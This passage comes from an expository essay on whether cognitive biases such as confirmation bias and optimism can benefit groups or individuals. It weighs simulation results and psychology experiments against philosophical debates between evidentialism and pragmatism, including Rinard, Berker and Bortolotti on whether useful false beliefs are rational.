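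In the main simulations, biased members had learning rates of 0.15 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for disconfirming ones, while unbiased members had a single rate of 0.10. Groups had between 1 and 20 members and played for 100 rounds. The options won 30% and 10% of the time in the poor environment, 60% and 40% in the mixed one, and 90% and 70% in the rich one.

Biased groups earned more than unbiased ones in every condition except for lone learners in the mixed environment and groups of fewer than four in the rich one. Larger groups could also tolerate a stronger bias. In 200-round simulations of the rich environment, a bias with a ratio of 3 between the learning rates began to help at a group size of about two, while a ratio of 9 began to help only at a size between four and six.

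Scarcity matters because, when wins are common, a biased member's estimates of both options rise towards the same limit, as they can for a lone learner. In a larger group, someone else is more likely to try the option a member has rejected, and that person's losses bring the member's estimate of it back down. Performance was best at a ratio between 2 and 3 in the mixed and rich environments, while in the poor environment a stronger bias kept helping until the benefit levelled off.

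After 1,000 rounds in the rich environment, members of unbiased groups of five chose the better option 84% of the time, compared with 95% in groups with a ratio of 3 and 87% in groups with a ratio of 9. Members of unbiased pairs chose it 85% of the time, but those in pairs with a ratio of 9 did so only 69% of the time. In strongly biased pairs, one member often settled on the better option while the other did much worse.

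These gains come mainly from making up for noisy choices, as they do for a lone learner. With the noise that Bergerot and colleagues assume, a member with correct estimates would choose the better option only 83% of the time in the rich environment. The unbiased groups already do about this well, so information from a larger group can't help them much. Biased members do better because they exaggerate the difference between the options, and the group helps to stop them exaggerating it in favour of the worse option. Unbiased members could do as well by choosing less randomly.

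### Arguing for one side

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber give a different reason why bias might suit groups. In their argumentative theory, people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge the arguments others make to them. People trying to persuade search for arguments for their own side, which looks like confirmation bias when they reason alone. In a debate, each side can concentrate on its own case and leave the other to find the flaws. The group then hears better arguments for both views than if each person had tried to cover both sides.

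Experiments show that discussion can greatly improve reasoning. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone found the answer, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member would have found the answer alone, about 40% would have done so. Discussion therefore seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

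This experiment doesn't show that the groups needed biased members, because it had no unbiased groups for comparison. The puzzle also has an answer that people can prove to each other, but many political and practical questions don't. Debate divides the work of finding arguments for and against a view only if people disagree. When everyone starts on the same side, each person adds arguments for it and nobody looks for the flaws.

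The theory also requires that people judge arguments more fairly than they produce them. If they dismissed every opposing argument, the group could split permanently, as in Gabriel and O'Connor's model with a strict cut-off. People can look for arguments on one side without holding a false belief. For example, a lawyer can build a strong case for a client while correctly expecting to lose.

The philosopher Uwe Peters applies research on reasoning and confirmation bias to science. He argues that values that push researchers towards a predetermined conclusion can make science more reliable at the group level, even when they harm an individual's thinking. His argument runs against the common view that researchers should resist any such values.

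### Individual and group standards can come apart

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) prove in *The Independence Thesis* that a learning method can succeed for one person but fail for a group, and vice versa. They count a method as successful if the probability of choosing a best option approaches 1 in the long run.

A method of choosing theories can work for a lone scientist but fail in a group. For example, a scientist might usually use the theory that has done best so far, but in round n try a random one with probability 1/n. The expected number of random trials is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and grows without limit, so the scientist never stops trying other theories. But if scientists experiment less when they have colleagues to learn from, and use 1/n² when they have two, the expected number of random trials per person never exceeds 1.65. A group of three such scientists can therefore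 abandon the best theory forever.

The second example is a method that fails for a scientist working alone but works in a group. Each scientist has a favourite theory, which they try with probability 1/n in round n. Otherwise, they use the theory that has done best so far. A scientist working alone may never test anything except a bad favourite. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, the best one gets tested properly, and the other scientists are gradually persuaded by its success.

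A group is guaranteed to succeed if every member uses a method that would succeed in any network, whatever methods the other members used. But a group can also succeed when its members' methods would fail in some networks, as the example of the scientists with favourites shows.

These theorems concern methods of choosing, not biased beliefs. A scientist can judge a favourite theory's prospects correctly and still keep returning to it out of loyalty. The theorems also don't establish how long success takes or how much the members lose before then.

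### Could unbiased members divide the work?

If the members of a group can agree on a plan, they can explore without bias. Suppose that, in the simulations with 100 doctors, 50 agree to prescribe the new drug for 70 rounds, after which everyone follows the combined results. Those 70 rounds would produce 3.5 million treatments, enough to identify the better drug 99.99% of the time, whereas the ring took 1,977 rounds.

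Such a plan requires some people to do what looks worse for them, so they may need a reward. In the village, the other 49 people could each promise one minute of help to whoever tries the new path. An unbiased villager would then gain 5 minutes on average by trying it. Research funders can similarly support laboratories that test unpopular theories. A bias is most plausibly useful where nobody can organise or enforce such an arrangement.

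In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) doubt that many real groups owe their success to irrational members, because it would be quite a coincidence if people's errors systematically helped the group. Their main example is an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence.

Suppose diners choose between two restaurants one after another. Each can see where earlier diners went and has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same restaurant, an unbiased third diner follows them even when their own impression disagrees, because two impressions outweigh one, and everyone after that does the same. In about 16% of long queues, most diners end up at the worse restaurant, although their combined impressions would almost always identify the better one.

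Someone far down the queue is right about 84% of the time if they follow the crowd and only 70% of the time if they trust their own impression, but trusting their own impression gives later diners new evidence. Rich and Liu compare this to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They argue that researchers should look for reasons why such cooperation might be rational before attributing it to error. A diner who wants to help others can ignore the crowd while knowing that it is probably right. Diners would do better still to post their private impressions online and then eat wherever the evidence points. Later diners would get the same information without anyone having to choose a restaurant they expected to be worse.

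When a group relies on bias, the people who bear the losses may not be the ones who benefit. The villager who overrates the path wastes an hour of their own time if it is a dead end, but if a stubborn doctor is wrong, the patients suffer, and they may not know that they are part of an experiment.

This also makes it harder to explain why such a bias would last. In contests over a prize, overconfidence can spread even though it leaves everyone worse off. Here, a bias that helps the whole group could die out because unbiased members enjoy its benefits without taking the risks. Bergerot and colleagues, and Gabriel and O'Connor, gave every member of a group the same bias, so their results compare whole groups. Researchers could test whether the bias also helps the person who has it by putting one unbiased member in a biased group and comparing how that member does with how the others do.

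## Whether a useful bias is a rational one

A doctor who stubbornly holds a belief about a drug may help colleagues find the better one without having good reason for that belief. Some defenders of useful biases also call such beliefs rational. An argument for that conclusion needs at least four premises.

1. People with the biased belief do better, by some standard, than they would by updating without bias.
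2. They could not get that benefit without the biased belief.
3. The standard is the right one for judging what people should believe.
4. A belief that does best by the right standard is rational, even if the evidence is against it.

The evidence that biases help people do better is mixed. Confidence helped participants persuade employers in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, but raising people's hopes did not significantly improve their scores in the tests by Tenney and colleagues. Showing that people needed the false belief is even harder. A lawyer who felt confident while knowing the true odds would do better than one who misjudged them. Experiments alone can't settle the remaining premises, which concern what counts as doing well and what makes a belief rational.

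### Better by which standard?

Suppose that young men in a seafaring society can join a trading voyage on which 30% of the crew drown. Survivors return rich and have four children each, while men who stay at home have two. Everyone who doesn't drown lives happily for another 40 years. A man will sail only if he thinks his chance of drowning is below 10%, so men who know the true risk stay at home, and men who think it is 5% sail.

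| Average result | Correct belief, stays at home | Biased belief, sails |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 2.8 |
| Wealth, if survivors have 20 units and others 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Happy years | 40 | 28 |
| Error in the estimated risk | 0 points | 25 points |

The bias increases reproduction and wealth but reduces happiness and accuracy. It also goes against the man's own priorities, because he would have refused to sail if he had known the risk.

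Natural selection would favour this bias if children inherited it. But in a later society where rich people have no more children than anyone else, the bias would reduce the average number of children from 2 to 1.4. So a bias that spread in the past may no longer increase reproduction, and may never have served the goals of the people who had it.

*Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) draws the same distinction between what helps genes spread and what helps a person achieve their goals. The two usually coincide, as when people avoid walking into things, but they can conflict. Suppose a reward is behind the left door 70% of the time and the right door 30% of the time. In such experiments, rats and humans tend to choose each door about as often as it holds the reward. They then find the reward 58% of the time, but would find it 70% of the time if they always chose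 the left door. Stanovich and West cite Gigerenzer's demonstration that this habit could still be evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare alternatives could not displace it once it was common.

Some evolutionary psychologists think that rationality shouldn't be measured against modern goals. DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, reply to Stanovich and West that the mind evolved to make adaptive inferences, not logical ones. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, ask what justifies judging human rationality by methods developed for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge, and answer "Nothing." This is a reasonable position for a biologist studying what a mental mechanism evolved to do. It is little help to a patient deciding whether to have an operation, because the patient has to judge that decision by their own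 goals.

People can also do badly when judged by their own goals. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees that researchers should look at whether people achieve their goals, as well as whether they follow the rules of logic and probability, but presents extensive evidence that people often fail to achieve those goals, both in practical matters and in forming accurate beliefs.

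### Is it really an error?

Another way to defend a supposed bias is to deny that it is one. The experimenters may have applied the wrong rule, or participants may have understood the question in a different but sensible way. Stanovich and West reply that these defences look only at the most common answer and ignore who gives the other answers. They use the principle, from a 1974 article by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, that a rule is probably the right one if people accept it more readily the better they understand the problem.

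One test was the "Linda problem", which describes a woman who sounds like a feminist and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 121 of 150 participants rated it higher, and their average score on the SAT, an American university admission test, was 82 points lower than that of the 29 who avoided the mistake. In a version of Wason's card puzzle, the 17 participants who found the standard answer averaged 83 points more on the SAT than the other 197. If the usual answers were the best ones, it would be strange for higher-scoring participants to avoid them.

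But the pattern doesn't hold for every bias. Stanovich and West also asked participants about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The probability that someone with a positive result has the disease is just under 2%, because there are about 50 false alarms for each real case. Yet participants who answered more than 90% had higher cognitive ability, on average, than those who answered less than 10%. Stanovich and West also found no consistent link between overconfidence and cognitive ability.

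Ability is therefore only a clue to which answer is right. Able participants may also be better at guessing what an experimenter wants. For the disease question, simple counting shows that 2% is correct, regardless of who gives that answer.

The wording of a question matters too. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop compare two experiments on the disease question. When researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School for a percentage, 18% answered correctly. When Cosmides and Tooby gave other participants the problem in numbers of people, 76% did. Samuels and colleagues conclude that much of the dispute is rhetorical, because people can make systematic errors on some problems and still have mental mechanisms that work well when information comes in a suitable form.

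### Whether a benefit is a reason to believe

Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief is rational when it is beneficial and nothing better could replace it. William Clifford argued in 1877 that it is wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Evidentialists similarly hold that only evidence bears on what a person should believe. William James defended the opposing view in 1896, and pragmatists follow him in counting the benefits of a belief as reasons to hold it.

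In *Equal treatment for belief*, Rinard (2018) argues that the same principles should govern beliefs and actions. If you should choose the action with the highest expected value, you should also have the belief with the highest expected value, among those you are able to have. One of Rinard's examples is a patient who is more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. Evidentialists would have to tell her to be pessimistic, which Rinard thinks is plainly the wrong advice.

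An evidentialist could suggest that the patient merely act as though she will recover. That may be enough in some cases, but Rinard points out that in others only a real belief will help. A subtler reply is that she should make herself believe she will recover, perhaps by taking a pill, even though she should not believe it. Rinard objects that nobody can follow both pieces of advice, since taking the pill produces the belief.

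Other evidentialists say that people should try to have the beneficial belief but should not actually have it. Rinard answers with a story about two mines in which hundreds of miners are trapped. A billionaire will rescue the people in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. Both captains try to believe it. One succeeds and saves his team, while the other fails and his team dies. On the evidentialists' view, the captain who failed did everything right and the one who saved his team did not, which Rinard thinks is backwards.

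An evidentialist can admire the first captain for saving lives while denying that he has any reason to think the number of stars is even. Rinard accepts that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, but prefers pragmatism partly because it needs only one theory for beliefs and actions. *Evidentialism doesn't make an exception for belief* (2021) disputes this advantage, arguing that evidentialism also fits into a unified account.

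Part of the disagreement is about the word "should". Rinard means what a person should believe once everything relevant has been considered. An evidentialist may mean only what the evidence supports. The two positions are compatible if that narrower standard does not by itself determine what to believe. *The Game of Belief* proposes a reconciliation of this kind, accepting that evidence determines whether a belief is correct but holding that only practical reasons have authority over what people ought to believe. Evidence usually matters on this view too, because true beliefs are so important in practice.

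Even a pragmatist can't easily defend a bias. In *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), Rinard argues that evidence for a claim is never a reason to believe it merely because it is evidence. But Rinard also emphasises that true beliefs help people with tasks such as finding a shop or buying insurance, so evidence usually gives them a reason to believe. A pragmatist who recommends a false belief must therefore count all the harm that belief might do in other decisions.

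### Buying many truths with one falsehood

A defender of useful biases could also argue that a false belief is justified if it makes a person's other beliefs more accurate. Hilary Greaves described an imaginary case of this kind in 2013. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is the probability she gives to the existence of the child in front of her. If Emily knows this and forms correct beliefs about the ten, the expected total of her squared errors is

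(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − x/2) × (x/2)

If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten children is as likely to come out as to stay inside. Her best option is to give each a probability of 0.5, for a total error of 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, x is 0 and all ten will come out. She is then completely wrong about one child and completely right about ten, for a total error of 1. Greaves and Wallace's earlier result, that Bayesian updating has the highest expected accuracy, doesn't cover this case because Emily's belief affects whether the children come out.

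In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker discusses a less fanciful example from Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can get funding only from a religious organisation that supports believers, and is too bad a liar to pretend to believe. The grant would lead to many true beliefs about important scientific questions. Berker argues that if the scientist came to believe in God for this reason, the belief would not be justified, however many scientific truths it led to.

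Berker claims that whether a belief is justified never depends on how it affects the accuracy of beliefs about other matters. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after a similar idea in ethics. Many people think that a doctor should not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Berker thinks that trade-offs between propositions are never acceptable, although some trade-offs between people do seem acceptable, such as allowing a few to suffer to prevent a much larger tragedy.

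Judging methods instead of individual beliefs doesn't avoid the problem, because a method that produced a belief in God whenever that belief would bring in a valuable grant could lead to more true beliefs overall than a method that did not. Another response counts only the accuracy of a person's present beliefs, which excludes the scientist's future discoveries. Berker replies that there is no obvious reason why true beliefs should matter today but not tomorrow. People thinking through a hard question are also trying to reach a true belief later, when they have finished.

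A pragmatist can accept Berker's conclusion about justification and still advise the scientist to believe in God, since the grant would be valuable. But if Berker is right, accuracy gained elsewhere doesn't support the false belief itself. If a doctor's stubbornness helps colleagues discover which drug is better, their discovery doesn't justify the doctor's earlier confidence.

### Irrational but innocent

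In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs*, Bortolotti (2020) defends some false beliefs without calling them rational. A belief is "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant benefit to a person's knowledge or understanding that they could not get otherwise. Bortolotti's example is a poor public speaker who believes they are brilliant. Without this belief, they would be too nervous to give a talk and would never hear the audience's feedback.

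The idea of innocence comes from self-defence in law, where hitting an attacker is acceptable because it prevents something worse. It would still be better to stop the attacker without violence, just as it would be better for the speaker to find courage without a false belief. Bortolotti therefore denies that innocence justifies a belief. The speaker still has too little evidence for the belief, however useful the feedback is.

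Whether a useful bias is rational depends largely on which alternatives count as available. A speaker who could overcome their nerves by rehearsing would not need a false belief in their own brilliance. Even if that belief gets a speaker onto the stage, it might lead them to dismiss the audience's feedback, which helps only if they are willing to learn from it.

*Motivated Irrationality, Epistemic Innocence, White Ignorance* objects that Bortolotti's conditions excuse too much. The philosopher Charles Mills uses "white ignorance" to mean false beliefs about race, and failures to notice racial injustice, that white people's social position encourages. Such beliefs could meet Bortolotti's conditions even though they wrong other people. The article therefore proposes adding a condition that takes the community into account, not only the benefit to the believer.

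### Good habits and unjustified beliefs

Many of the biases that people defend are general habits, and a good habit can still produce a bad belief in a particular case. The take-the-best rule, for example, led to the false conclusion that New York had a higher rate of homelessness than Chicago. Someone who knew only a few facts about each city could reasonably accept that conclusion, but someone who had also read the homelessness figures could not defend it by saying that the rule usually works.

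A fearful walker's habit of taking sticks for snakes can be useful on average, but that is no reason to keep believing that an object is a snake after picking it up and seeing that it is a stick. A defender can still recommend the habit if the walker can't suspend it in individual cases without losing its benefits. That would show that it is rational to develop or keep the habit, not that each belief it produces is rational.

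### Choosing to be biased

A person may not be able to adopt a bias deliberately, even if it would be beneficial. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, optimism works only if the person is unaware of it, but working out the best amount requires knowing the true odds.

Rinard accepts that people can't choose many of their beliefs at will, but notes that they can influence them indirectly. They can pay more attention to some evidence than others, or follow Blaise Pascal's advice to spend time with people who already have the belief they want. Some evidentialists object that a benefit can't be the reason for which a person believes something, and so can't count in favour of believing it. According to *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), the usual pragmatist replies depend on the disputable assumption that people can believe something without any evidence.

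A person could instead let someone else manage the bias. A coach who knows an athlete's true chances might encourage the athlete to overestimate them. This requires the coach to be unbiased and the athlete to trust the coach without knowing about the exaggeration. If the athlete finds out, they may stop believing the coach's encouragement even when it is accurate.

People who are already biased may also misjudge what a bias will do for them. In the first online maths test by Tenney and colleagues, predictors expected optimism to raise scores by about 12 points, but the actual difference was 1.3. Suppose the same optimism also led to bad decisions that were as harmful as losing 5 points. Someone who trusted the prediction would adopt the bias expecting to gain 7 points, but would lose almost 4. Deciding whether to be biased therefore requires an accurate estimate of the benefits, and someone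 who has become biased may no longer have one when circumstances change.

### What ordinary people endorse

*Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reviews evidence that people sometimes openly approve of biased beliefs. Psychologists often assume instead that people want to be objective and don't notice when they fail. In one study, participants read about a person whose spouse was terminally ill and would feel better if the person stayed hopeful. Participants said what the evidence supported, and then said the person ought to believe something more optimistic.

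In another study, participants read about a newly married man and agreed that his evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce. Some then read that he put the chance at 70%, in line with his evidence, while others read that he put it at zero. Participants judged the zero estimate more justified and were more inclined to say that he had enough evidence for it. This suggests that people treat loyalty as a reason for belief and also demand less evidence for beliefs they consider loyal.

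These studies give a reason not to treat evidentialism as common sense, since people don't always share its standard, but they don't show that the biased beliefs are rational. Participants may have been wrong about the consequences, as the predictors were about optimism and maths. Cusimano and Lombrozo add that people often overestimate how easily others can change their beliefs, so they may ask a worried husband or wife to be more confident than is possible.

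People who value evidence and open-mindedness more highly also tend to make more accurate predictions, on subjects from basketball to world events. Someone who would rather be loyal than accurate should therefore expect to be wrong more often. This doesn't show that their preference is mistaken, and Cusimano and Lombrozo accept that biased reasoning is not necessarily bad reasoning.

Ordinary people's advice can also be hard to follow. Tenney and colleagues' participants wanted people to be accurate when making a decision and optimistic when carrying it out. Suppose a business has a 30% chance of succeeding, and its owner raises their estimate to 70% after opening. The business then has a bad year, which is three times as likely for a business that will fail as for one that will succeed. An unbiased owner who had kept the 30% estimate would lower it to 13%, while the overconfident owner would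 lower theirs to 44%. If the business is worth continuing only when its chance of success is above 25%, the unbiased owner will close it and the overconfident one will keep putting money into it.
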